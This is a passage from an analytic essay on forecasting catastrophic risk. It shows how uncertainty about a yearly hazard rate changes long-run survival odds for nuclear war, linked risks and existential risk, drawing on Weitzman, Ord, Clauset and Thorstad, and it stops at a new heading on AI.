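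A forecaster who weighs this evidence and says "1% this year" usually means that the true hazard rate could be 0.1%, 3% or something else, and that 1% is the average of those possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one seems. Eighty years without a war should therefore lower the forecaster's estimate. It would not if the rate were known to be 1%, as it is for a coin weighted to land on "war" one time in a hundred.

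Suppose the hazard rate for war is either 0.1% or 1.9% a year, and the forecaster finds the two equally likely. The forecast for this year is the average, 1%. Under either rate the years are independent, but the forecaster doesn't know which rate is the true one, and a quiet year is slightly more likely under the lower one. After one quiet year, the forecast for the next falls from 1% to 0.992%. After a hundred quiet years, the forecaster should be 86% confident in the lower rate, and the forecast for the following year is 0.35%. So for someone who doesn't know the rate, the years are not independent, even if nothing that happens in one year affects any other.

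### Averaging the survival curves

The chance of getting through a century without war is 90.5% at the lower rate and 14.7% at the higher one. The forecaster gives each rate half the weight, so their overall chance is the average of the two, 52.6%. Compounding the average rate of 1% gives only 36.6%.

The first method can never give a lower answer than the second. A graph of century survival against the hazard rate falls steeply at first and then flattens, because survival can't go below zero. Moving from 1% down to 0.1% therefore adds 54 percentage points of survival, while moving up by the same amount, from 1% to 1.9%, takes away only 22. Mathematicians call a curve that bends this way convex, and Jensen's inequality says that the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average point. For survival over T years,

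E[(1 − p)^T] ≥ (1 − E[p])^T

where p is the hazard rate and E[...] means the average over all its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The two sides are equal if T is one year or if only one rate is possible.

Over two years the gap is exactly the variance of the rate, which measures how spread out its possible values are:

E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − E[p])² + Var(p)

In the example, the variance is 0.009², or 0.000081, so doubt about the rate raises the chance of two years without a catastrophe only slightly, from 98.010% to 98.018%. Over a century, it raises the chance of no catastrophe by 16 percentage points.

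This calculation only averages over the rates that might be true today. It doesn't require anyone to be around later to revise the forecast, so the dispute about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence doesn't affect it.

### A full example

Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of past catastrophes and past quiet years. Under a Beta(1,99) belief, the average rate is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Low rates are more plausible than high ones, with a 63% chance that the true rate is below 1% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%.

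The density of this belief at each rate p is 99(1 − p)^98. To get the survival probability, multiply the chance of surviving T years at each rate by the density there, and add up the results over all rates from 0 to 1:

S(T) = ∫ (1 − p)^T × 99(1 − p)^98 dp = 99/(99 + T)

By Bayes' rule, the belief about the annual rate after T years without a catastrophe is Beta(1, 99 + T), which has an average of 1/(100 + T). The table compares this with a known rate of 1%.

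| Years | Survival, known rate of 1% | Survival, Beta(1,99) belief | Yearly estimate after that many quiet years, Beta(1,99) belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.8% | 0.91% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 66.4% | 0.67% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 49.7% | 0.50% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 33.1% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.0% | 0.09% |

After 80 years without a war, the yearly estimate is 1/180, or about 0.56%. The survival probability falls more and more slowly, because the futures still free of war are mostly those where the rate was always low. The median wait for a war is 99 years under the Beta belief, compared with 69 years under a known rate.

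Dependence between the years makes the total risk smaller if the years are related because they share an unknown rate, although Alex Tabarrok denied that dependence has this effect. His figure of nearly 60% for the chance of a nuclear war in a child's lifetime falls to 47% under a Beta belief with the same average and the same first parameter. That is still very high, but it makes a nuclear war in the child's lifetime no longer more likely than not.

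### Exchangeable models

The Effective Altruism Forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* uses simulation to compare a known yearly risk of nuclear war with an uncertain one. It first assumes a 5% yearly risk, chosen to make the difference easy to see. If the rate is known, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6%. If the rate is uncertain but also averages 5% at the start, the chance is 17% (a Beta(1,19) belief gives 16%). With more realistic inputs, the chance of nuclear war within a century is 76% if the rate is known and 57% if it isn't.

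The post recommends replacing the coin-flip model with an exchangeable one, in which the probability of a history doesn't depend on the order of its years. For example, a century whose only nuclear war comes in 2040 is as likely as one whose only war comes in 2090. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn one coin from a bag of coins whose biases may differ, then tossed that coin forever. The coin-flip model is the special case in which every coin in the bag has the same bias.

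An exchangeable model lets the forecaster learn the rate, but it can't represent a rate that itself rises or falls over time, because then the order of the years would matter. The post presents the model as a first step, which seems right.

The difference between the two approaches is greatest when the doubt is about whether a danger exists at all. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how much weight to give the far future, argues that superintelligent AI is one such case, because it may turn out to be impossible. It quotes Talbot Page's remark that for such a hypothesis "there is only one 'trial.'" Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and, if real, carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe this year is 0.1%. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below 90%, however long the period, because there is a 90% chance that the danger isn't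 real. A risk known to be 0.1% a year would leave a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years and almost no chance of getting through ten thousand.

### Weitzman's declining discount rates

Economists found the same result while studying interest rates. Discounting converts a future cost or benefit into its value today. At a constant rate r, a dollar t years from now is worth exp(−rt) dollars today. This is the approximate survival formula with an interest rate in place of the hazard rate. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that because nobody knows what the return on capital will be centuries from now, we should average the discount factors, exp(−rt), instead of the rates. The effective rate then starts at the average of the possible rates and declines toward the lowest of them.

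The effect can be very large. Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 11%, averaging 6%. If the rate were known to be 6%, a million dollars of climate damage a century from now would count as about $2,500 today. Averaging the discount factors for 1% and 11% instead gives about $184,000, nearly all of it from the 1% case. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, explains that the higher rates "effectively discount themselves exponentially out of existence". High hazard rates contribute almost nothing to a long-run survival estimate for the same reason.

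The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future partly because humanity might die out, and put that chance at 0.1% a year. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes, this leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's rate was at least ten times too high. If someone finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 18%, the average of the survival chances under the two rates. Compounding the average of the two rates would give 0.4%. Over one century, both methods give about 95%.

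Weitzman's result has been controversial in economics for a reason that doesn't apply to survival. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post about the length of humanity's future, Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that judging a project by its expected value at the future date, instead of its expected value today, makes the effective rate rise toward the highest possible rate. Neither criterion is obviously worse. Most participants in the debate still think something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though they disagree about why. Survival doesn't require a choice between criteria, because the ordinary rules of probability make the chance that humanity is still alive at a given date the average of its chances under each possible rate.

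The post estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result to dispute this estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the long-run rate is practically zero, humanity has nearly a 10% chance of surviving for any given length of time, however long, no matter how bad the other possibilities are. An estimate of 8,200 years therefore requires great confidence that the rate will not become that low. Shulman thinks it might because of how technology will change the world, which is a separate matter from doubt about today's rate.

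A drawback is that the most optimistic estimate ends up dominating. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025), which averages over people's differing discount rates, describes the very long run as "a dictatorship of the patient". The same happens with nuclear estimates. Six of the eight sources in the table Graves compiled have a single yearly figure, and these range from 0.1% to 1.4%, with an average of 0.57%. Giving the six equal weight makes the chance of a century without nuclear war 61%, against 57% if one compounds the average. Over a thousand years the chances are 7.4% and 0.3%. But five sixths of that 7.4% comes from the lowest figure, which is very weak support for a thousand-year forecast because Graves derived it from a remark in a 2015 report that "some estimates" put the risk at around 10% in the next century or so.

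### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. The writer Nassim Taleb attributes the effect to things growing more robust under stress. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that it can also arise when the thing doesn't change, as long as the observer doesn't know its hazard rate.

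Ord starts from a problem that Pierre-Simon Laplace posed in the early nineteenth century. An urn contains an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and repeats this n times, getting white every time. If every mixture seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). The median number of further draws before a black ball is about n, so the longer the run has lasted, the longer it should continue. Ord points out that the urn stays the same throughout and only the observer changes.

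Laplace's reasoner would hold a Beta(1,99) belief after 98 white balls. Applied to the 71 years without nuclear war from 1955 to 2026, Laplace's rule gives a 1.4% chance of war in the next year. It gives a 58% chance over the next century, while compounding 1.4% a year gives 75%. These two century figures are close to the forum post's more realistic pair. But the rule also implies, oddly, that in 1955, before any quiet years, the chance of war in the first year was 50%.

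The same reasoning affects David Gross's "35 years". If his 2% annual risk is the mean of a Beta(1,49) distribution, the median wait for a nuclear war is 49 years instead of 34. If 2060 arrives without one, the estimated annual risk will have fallen to 1.2%, and the median wait from then on will be 83 years. This would be true even if nuclear weapons had become no safer, because the years without a war would be evidence that the annual risk was probably below 2% from the start.

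Ord also finds that the effect can persist when the true hazard rate is increasing. If the rate rises as a fixed power of time and its overall scale is uncertain, a long period without a catastrophe can still lower the estimated risk, because the evidence that the scale is small outweighs the increase. If the rate grows exponentially, the effect disappears. Human mortality grows exponentially in later life, which may be why a person of 90 can't expect to outlive a person of 30.

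### How much difference it makes

Over a decade or so, the correction for doubt about the rate is too small to matter. Replacing a fixed annual risk of 1% with a Beta(1,99) distribution, which has the same average, raises the chance of ten years without a catastrophe by less than half a percentage point.

It is also small if we already have plenty of evidence about the rate. As Ord notes, actuaries have seen millions of human lifespans, so they learn very little from one more person's survival to a given age. Similarly, another century without extinction should barely change Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound on the natural extinction rate, which already rests on at least two thousand such centuries.

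Between these extremes, the answer depends on the forecaster's prior, or starting belief. Under all four priors in the next table, the chance of catastrophe this year is 1%.

| Belief about the yearly rate | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years | Yearly estimate after 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 1% |
| Beta(10,990), probably close to 1% | 38% | 0.1% | 0.93% |
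| Beta(1,99), could easily be much lower | 50% | 9% | 0.56% |
| Beta(0.1,9.9), probably near zero but possibly several percent | 78% | 63% | 0.11% |

An estimate of 1% for this year therefore doesn't determine the chance of surviving a century or a millennium. Forecasters must also say how unsure they are of the rate, and very few do. The problem is familiar in other fields. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a machine-learning paper, plots several priors with the same average hazard and gets a different survival curve from each. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about time in biology, economics and machine learning, describes a family of such curves, including the hyperbola that psychologists use to model impatience, which has nearly the same shape as 99/(99 + T). As the spread of possible rates narrows, the curves approach the constant-rate exponential.

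The lowest rates matter most over long periods, and there is the least evidence about them. A record of 71 years can't distinguish 0.1% a year from 0.001%. If a forecaster is certain that the rate is at least 0.1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is at most about 1 in 22,000. Ord makes the same point more generally, saying that the Lindy effect eventually fades if the rate is sure to be above some minimum. A case for a very long future therefore needs some reason to think the rate could be close to zero, not just doubt about the rate.

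Doubt about the annual rate improves the long-run odds if the average rate stays the same. But people often express uncertainty as a central figure and a margin, such as "0.1%, give or take a factor of ten", which can raise the average. If that means equal chances of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the average is 0.37%. The chance of surviving a century is then 75%, compared with 90% for someone who is sure of 0.1%. So a forecaster who becomes less sure of a low estimate may have to raise their estimate of the risk over the next century. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival is higher with the uncertain rate, at 42% compared with 37%.

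The risk this year is the same under every belief in the table, so a person with any of them has equal reason to prevent a war in the next twelve months.

### From a century back to a year

Some analysts do the reverse and convert a forecast for a century into a yearly rate. Graves does this with the 10% from the 2015 report, calculating 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or 0.105% a year. The formula assumes that the forecaster expects the same rate every year. Someone who is unsure of the rate expects more of the risk to come early, because the risk in 2090 matters only if there has been no catastrophe before then, and in that case the rate was probably low.

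If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of nuclear war over the next century, the constant-rate formula puts the risk at 0.69% a year. If the forecaster is unsure of the rate and a Beta(1,100) distribution describes that doubt, the century risk is still 50%, but the risk is 0.99% this year and would fall to 0.50% after a hundred years without a nuclear war. In that case, the formula understates this year's risk by almost a third. The error is small for a century forecast of 10%, where the formula gives 0.105% for this year and the matching Beta distribution gives 0.111%. It is large for a forecast of 90%, where the formula gives 2.3% and the Beta distribution gives 8.3%.

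The correct conversion again depends on how unsure the forecaster is, which is a reason to ask forecasters about several periods instead of converting one answer into another. Rob Wiblin's three questions cover two successive centuries. The answer to the third is 75% if the centuries are independent and 67% with the Beta(1,100) belief.

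## Rates that change and risks that are linked

Several of Alex Tabarrok's readers objected to compounding because the years are not independent. But compounding doesn't require independent years. The survival probability is always the product of the yearly chances of survival:

S(T) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − p_T)

where p₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, p₂ the rate in the second, and so on. Each hazard rate already takes survival up to that year as given, so the formula holds however the years affect one another. The error comes from using the same number for every year when the rate changes.

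When the yearly rates are small, the formula simplifies to

S(T) ≈ exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_T))

The total hazard is the sum of the annual hazards over a period. A total hazard of 0.1 leaves about a 90% chance of survival, 1 leaves 37%, and 3 leaves 5%. The chance of survival barely depends on how the hazard is spread over the period. Fifty years at 0.1% followed by fifty at 1.9% give a 36.5% chance, and a century at a steady 1% gives 36.6%. A forecaster who thinks 0.1% and 1.9% are equally likely to be the rate for the whole century gets 52.6%, because the unknown rate is the same every year, which links the risks across years.

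### Rates that fall or rise

If the hazard rate falls fast enough, the total hazard stays finite however long the period, and the catastrophe may never happen at all. Take a rate that starts at 1% and falls by 2% of itself every year, to 0.98%, then 0.96%, and so on. The total hazard over all future years is

0.01 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + ...) = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5

and exp(−0.5) is about 61%. Most of the danger comes early. The chance of getting through the first century is 65%, and a world that does so has a 94% chance of never having the catastrophe.

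A rate can also fall toward zero too slowly. If it goes 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the total hazard grows without limit and the survival probability approaches zero. The same happens if the rate falls quickly but stops at some minimum above zero.

| Hazard rate, starting at 1% a year | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 30 years | 2% | practically zero | zero |
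| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | zero |
| Falls as 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, ... | 50% | 9% | zero |
| Falls by 2% of itself a year, but never below 0.1% | 65% | 26% | zero |
| Falls by 2% of itself a year | 65% | 61% | 61% |

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues worked out this result for nuclear weapons in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989). If the yearly probability of nuclear war falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that one ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. That chance goes to 1 if the yearly probability doesn't fall, or if the proportion by which it falls shrinks at a constant rate. For example, suppose arms control cuts the yearly probability by 2% in the first year, 1.8% in the second, 1.62% in the third, and so on. A yearly probability that began at 1% would level off at about 0.82%, then compound like any other constant risk.

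The total hazard is roughly the starting rate divided by the yearly reduction, so halving the starting rate helps as much as doubling the reduction. Avenhaus and colleagues stress the reduction, which makes sense over very long periods but not over short ones. David Gross wants to bring the yearly risk of nuclear war from 2% down to 0.1%. If the rate dropped to 0.1% at once and stayed there, the chance of a century without nuclear war would be 90%. If the rate instead started at 2% and fell by 2% of its current value each year, the chance would be only 42%. The steady decline gives a better chance of avoiding nuclear war than the single cut only over periods longer than about a thousand years.

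A steady decline would also be hard to sustain forever. After 500 years, a rate that began at 1% would have to fall to about 1 in 2.4 million a year. James Scouras wrote that even a very low annual likelihood of nuclear war leads to near certainty over enough years, but his conclusion depends on his stated condition that the likelihood is "nondecreasing".

Gross thinks the risk has doubled in about thirty years. If a 1% annual rate kept doubling at that pace, the median wait for a war would be about 42 years instead of 69, and the rate would reach 10% after a century.

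### Whether wars come at a constant rate

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied the statistics of war in the 1940s, concluded that wars follow a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new war is the same every year, however long the world has been at peace. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. A constant rate fit the gaps between wars acceptably but not especially well, with a p-value of 0.13 in a test that usually rejects a model at 0.1 or below.

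Clauset also asked whether the "long peace" since the Second World War marks a real change. He classed a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of wars by deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size picked at random from the record. About 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. By his estimate, the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

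This is limited support for a constant rate. The data included only 24 large wars, so the test could easily miss a real change, and Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic one. The rate he tested is also for new wars anywhere in the world, and it could stay constant even if the chance that a war turns nuclear changed.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found larger changes when he counted all uses of force, not just wars. In a passage from his book *Only the Dead*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he says that outside the world wars the median rate of new conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He nevertheless found no long-term decline in war. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he suggests that international orders such as the Western liberal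 one keep peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. If so, the rate of war depends on how states group themselves, and there is no reason to expect those groupings to stay the same for a century.

Other researchers have looked for changes in how deadly wars are. Richardson thought the ups and downs might be "merely random", as Fagan, Knight and colleagues note in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019). Newer methods find a break around the middle of the twentieth century but don't date it precisely. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) puts it at 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds breaks at 1913 and 1946, but its method favors dates near those the analysts suggest, which were the start of each world war. Fewer deaths per war since 1946 could result from nuclear deterrence or good luck.

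Conflicts do cluster when the same two countries are involved. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between one dispute and the next for the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014. A dispute could be anything from a threat of force to a war. The gaps follow a power law, with many short ones and a few very long ones. This means that the hazard rate falls as peace lasts:

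hazard rate ≈ (γ − 1)/t

where t is the number of years since the last dispute ended and γ is a constant for each pair. For the United States and Russia, γ is about 2, so the yearly rate of a new dispute is about 10% after ten quiet years and 5% after twenty. The pattern can't show whether one dispute causes the next or whether both belong to the same tense period.

When Okamoto and colleagues ignored which states were fighting, the gaps between disputes fit a constant rate within each of five historical eras. The two results are compatible because many separate sequences, each with its own clusters, can look random when combined, as long as they don't influence one another. In the world wars, alliances pulled many pairs of states into war at once, so the assumption of independence failed for the largest wars, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

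Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. Using the same data, Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) counts 65 active conflicts involving at least one state, also a record. These figures don't contradict Clauset's, because they count conflicts under way in a year rather than new wars. But they are a reason to doubt that a two-century average is the right rate for the next ten years.

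### How flood and earthquake forecasters handle changing rates

Scientists who study natural hazards often start with a constant rate and replace it when they know something about the cause. The yearly chance of a flood may rise in a warming climate, or where new buildings and roads send more rain into a river. Hydrologists can let the chance of each flood size change with time or with a cause such as temperature. They then multiply the yearly chances of avoiding a flood to find the chance that a building avoids one throughout its life. If a house's yearly flood risk climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over a 30-year mortgage, its chance of flooding in that time is 36%, compared with 26% if the risk stays at 1%. A trend in a short record may be mostly noise, so it helps to have a physical reason to expect one.

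For a well-studied fault, seismologists can use a renewal model, in which the chance of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one. A large earthquake releases strain, which then takes decades or centuries to build up again. Suppose the gaps between large earthquakes on a fault are equally likely to be any length from 100 to 200 years. If 150 years have passed, the next one must come within 50 years, so the chance of one in the next 30 years is 60%. A constant rate with the same average gap would give 18%.

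Aftershocks follow the opposite pattern. They are most frequent just after the main earthquake, and their rate then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the elapsed time. The disputes that Okamoto and colleagues studied look much more like aftershocks than like a fault building up strain. Nothing in the record of conflicts supports treating nuclear war as a danger that builds up like strain in a fault, as people do when they say the world is "overdue" for one.

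Analysts can't fit a changing rate to past nuclear wars, but they can make the rate depend on the likely causes of war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* does this with 14 interrelated scenarios, which differ in, for example, whether a crisis or conventional war precedes nuclear war and whether there is a false alarm. A much simpler version shows why this is useful. Suppose the annual chance of nuclear war is 10% in five years of severe crisis each century and 0.1% in the other 95 years. The chance of a century without nuclear war is then 54%. Using the average rate for every year gives almost the same answer, 55%, but doesn't show that about 85% of the total hazard comes from the five crisis years.

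Slow-moving measures of risk miss such years. One example is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to indicate how close the world is to disaster. Scouras points out that the Cuban missile crisis happened while the clock showed falling risk. The coup attempt against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came in August 1991, and later that year the *Bulletin* moved the clock to seventeen minutes to midnight, its safest setting ever.

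### Risks with a common cause

Combining different risks over the same period also requires knowing how they are linked. If two catastrophes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%. It is 20% if they can't both happen, and 10% if they always happen together. So if the separate estimates are correct, a positive correlation makes at least one catastrophe less likely than it would be if the risks were independent.

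People usually worry about the reverse, that linked risks are worse than they look, and they can be, because the separate estimates may leave out the common cause. For example, a war between great powers could raise the chance of nuclear attack, give governments a reason to develop biological weapons, and push them to deploy AI before it is safe. The table uses invented figures for a century with a 20% chance of such a war.

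| Catastrophe | Chance if there is no great-power war | Chance if there is one | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| AI | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| At least one of these | 7.8% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Combining the three overall chances as if they were independent gives 11.2%, which is very close to the correct total. But estimating each danger assuming a peaceful century gives 7.8%, which misses almost a third of the risk. Preventing the war would cut the total by 3.3 percentage points, more than eliminating either the nuclear danger (about 1.5 points) or the pandemic danger (about 2.5 points).

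A 20% chance of a great-power war is plausible. Clauset's constant-rate model gives a 43% chance that a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War will occur within a hundred years. According to the Mershon Center, Braumoeller estimated about a 13% chance of a war in the next century with battle deaths exceeding 1% of the world's population, if wars remain as frequent as before.

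Some evidence supports particular links between risks, but it doesn't measure their size. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports on an exercise in which a conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war. The paper, written for the Heritage Foundation, argues for a stronger American nuclear posture in the region. An exercise can show only that such escalation is plausible, not how often it would happen. The war in Ukraine provides a real case of a conventional war weakening part of a nuclear arsenal. The Global Challenges Foundation describes a Ukrainian attack in June 2025 in which drones, probably trained with AI, damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers.

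Links can also reduce risk. Scouras notes that nuclear weapons may have prevented large conventional wars, so cutting arsenals could make such wars more likely. He thinks a small nuclear war would raise the chance of a larger one by breaking the taboo on nuclear use, but he acknowledges that it might strengthen the taboo instead.

Positive links are most dangerous when people could survive one disaster but not two. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening in a century, and civilization would recover from either one alone. The chance of both happening is 1% if they are independent and 10% if one always causes the other.

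The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, has commissioned research on how a nuclear attack could cause other disasters. In NTI's *White Paper* (2026) on cascading disasters, Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, warns that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could send food prices soaring and make water and power systems fail far from any explosion, just when governments were least able to respond. This could happen because food, water, energy, trade and finance depend heavily on one another, and companies and governments have built them for efficiency more than resilience. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) raise similar concerns about markets, supply chains and digital networks in *Global Nuclear Effects*, an earlier paper for the same project.

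These mechanisms are plausible, but they lack probabilities that could be used in a formula. They also don't show that a cascade would cause extinction, which is much harder than causing a famine or a depression. They do give reason to doubt estimates that calculate a nuclear war's death toll from its direct effects and treat every other danger as unchanged. Ritchie concludes that governments should build resilience as well as prevent nuclear use. In the example with two disasters, resilience would help by making one less likely to cause the other.

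### The time of perils

Humanity's long-term survival depends on whether the combined rate of existential catastrophe falls. Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is unusually high now but will later drop to a low level and stay there. Carl Sagan, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have all suggested that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the danger will pass when wisdom catches up.

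The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. He examined the hypothesis because it determines how much good people can do by reducing existential risk. Harris (2023), in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, explains Thorstad's argument with a simple model in which every century of human survival has the same value. If the risk is d this century and r in every later century, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is

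(1 − d)/r

At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, humanity survives 4 more centuries on average. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. At a constant 2%, the average is 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises it to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and removing this century's risk completely adds only one century. Halving a higher risk saves more lives now, but humanity is less likely to be around later to benefit.

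If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, the expected future is 800 centuries, and halving this century's risk adds 100. If the later risk is 1% per century, the same reduction adds only 10. The case for treating existential risk as far more important than other problems therefore seems to need a "time of perils", a temporary period of high risk, with very low risk afterward.

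Thorstad finds the argument from growing wisdom too vague and considers two more precise versions. In the first, countries learn to act together for the good of everyone. But some countries already hold about 15% of the world's people, which gives them a large stake in preventing a global disaster. Full cooperation would make that stake about seven times larger, which may not be enough to bring the risk below 1% per century. In the second, governments come to care more about future generations, but he doubts that they will be much more patient than their voters. He also considers whether settling other planets would make humanity safe. That might help against asteroids, but probably not against engineered diseases or AI with harmful goals, which worry people most.

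Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from economics. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a poor society accepts some risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth, because extra consumption is worth a lot to poor people. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, but they have more to lose by dying. They therefore spend a growing share of their resources on safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If the rate falls quickly enough, the total hazard stays finite, and humanity may survive indefinitely.

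Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later extended this model. They point out that faster growth can reduce the total risk even if it raises the yearly risk for a while, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If society moved through every stage twice as fast, with the same yearly rate at each stage, a total hazard of 0.5 would fall to 0.25, and the chance of never having a catastrophe would rise from 61% to 78%. This works only for state risks, which build up with time. If the danger comes from making each discovery, moving faster doesn't reduce the number of discoveries, and it may leave less time to prepare for them.

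Thorstad objects that the 2020 model makes risk depend on consumption, when technology is probably the main cause. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's later version partly answers this by making the risk depend on technology. Thorstad also doubts that more spending on safety will always work. A system for deflecting asteroids could have military uses, and might increase the danger it was meant to remove. The most serious problem seems to be that the model describes what a society ought to do, and real societies may not do it. The whole world benefits from safety that one country pays for, so each country has a reason to leave the spending to others.

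### Why other risks matter when reducing one

Other risks limit how much people gain from reducing one. Suppose a program permanently removes a 3% risk per century from engineered pandemics. If all other risks add up to 1% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries rises from 67% to 90%. If they add up to 20%, it rises only from 8% to 11%.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this point to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1% of itself. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, but left out every other way humanity might die out. Thorstad's formula for the number of years of human life that the program would add is

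10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

where b is the biological risk per century and r is the total risk per century. Since b is much smaller than r, the benefit is nearly proportional to 1/r². Raising the total risk from 1% to 20% therefore makes the program about 400 times less cost-effective.

Under one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk, the original cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. At a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the program reduces the risk only in this century, which Thorstad thinks is more realistic, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities. The program might still be worthwhile, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, but it would no longer be exceptionally cheap.

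Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom's claim that, if a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, cutting existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. He replies that this cut would require an enormous improvement in safety, because it applies to the cumulative risk over ten million centuries, not to the risk this century. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who make such arguments put the present risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

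### Replies to Thorstad

These results depend on a high risk that never falls, and some readers of Harris's summary thought that unlikely. The commenter Wei Dai asked what could cause a 10% risk in every century forever. Once a civilization has developed nearly all possible technology, no new invention can surprise it, and it can build defenses against every danger it knows about. A lasting high risk would need a threat that has no defense, or one whose defense costs more than anyone will pay. Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%. That is a guess, and it assumes that humanity survives long enough to reach that stage and that people can keep the defenses working for millions of years.

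Another commenter, Larks, complained that Thorstad had set aside the main reason many people expect the danger to end, which is that advanced AI might control other risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote because he thought the subject was too large for the same paper.

A more general reply works even if the danger probably won't pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it will drop to 0.1% after this century. Halving this century's risk then adds about 10.5 expected centuries instead of half a century, and nearly all of that gain comes from the less likely possibility. For the same reason, the lowest rates dominate any long-run survival estimate when the rate is uncertain. Thorstad's arguments may be good reasons to think a time of perils is unlikely, but to restore his conclusion, they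 would have to show that it is extremely unlikely. Even at a probability of 1%, the gain would be about 1.5 centuries, three times what it is without a time of perils.

The reply's weakness is that it makes the answer depend almost entirely on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. The reply also matters only to people who give great weight to the far future. A 20% risk over the next hundred years leaves an 80% chance of surviving that period, whatever happens to the rate afterward.

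## The claim that AI lowers total risk, and its break-even point

Larks complained that Thorstad's paper set aside the possibility that advanced AI could bring other risks under control. Some people think this possibility makes AI worth building even if it is dangerous.

### Bostrom's argument about order

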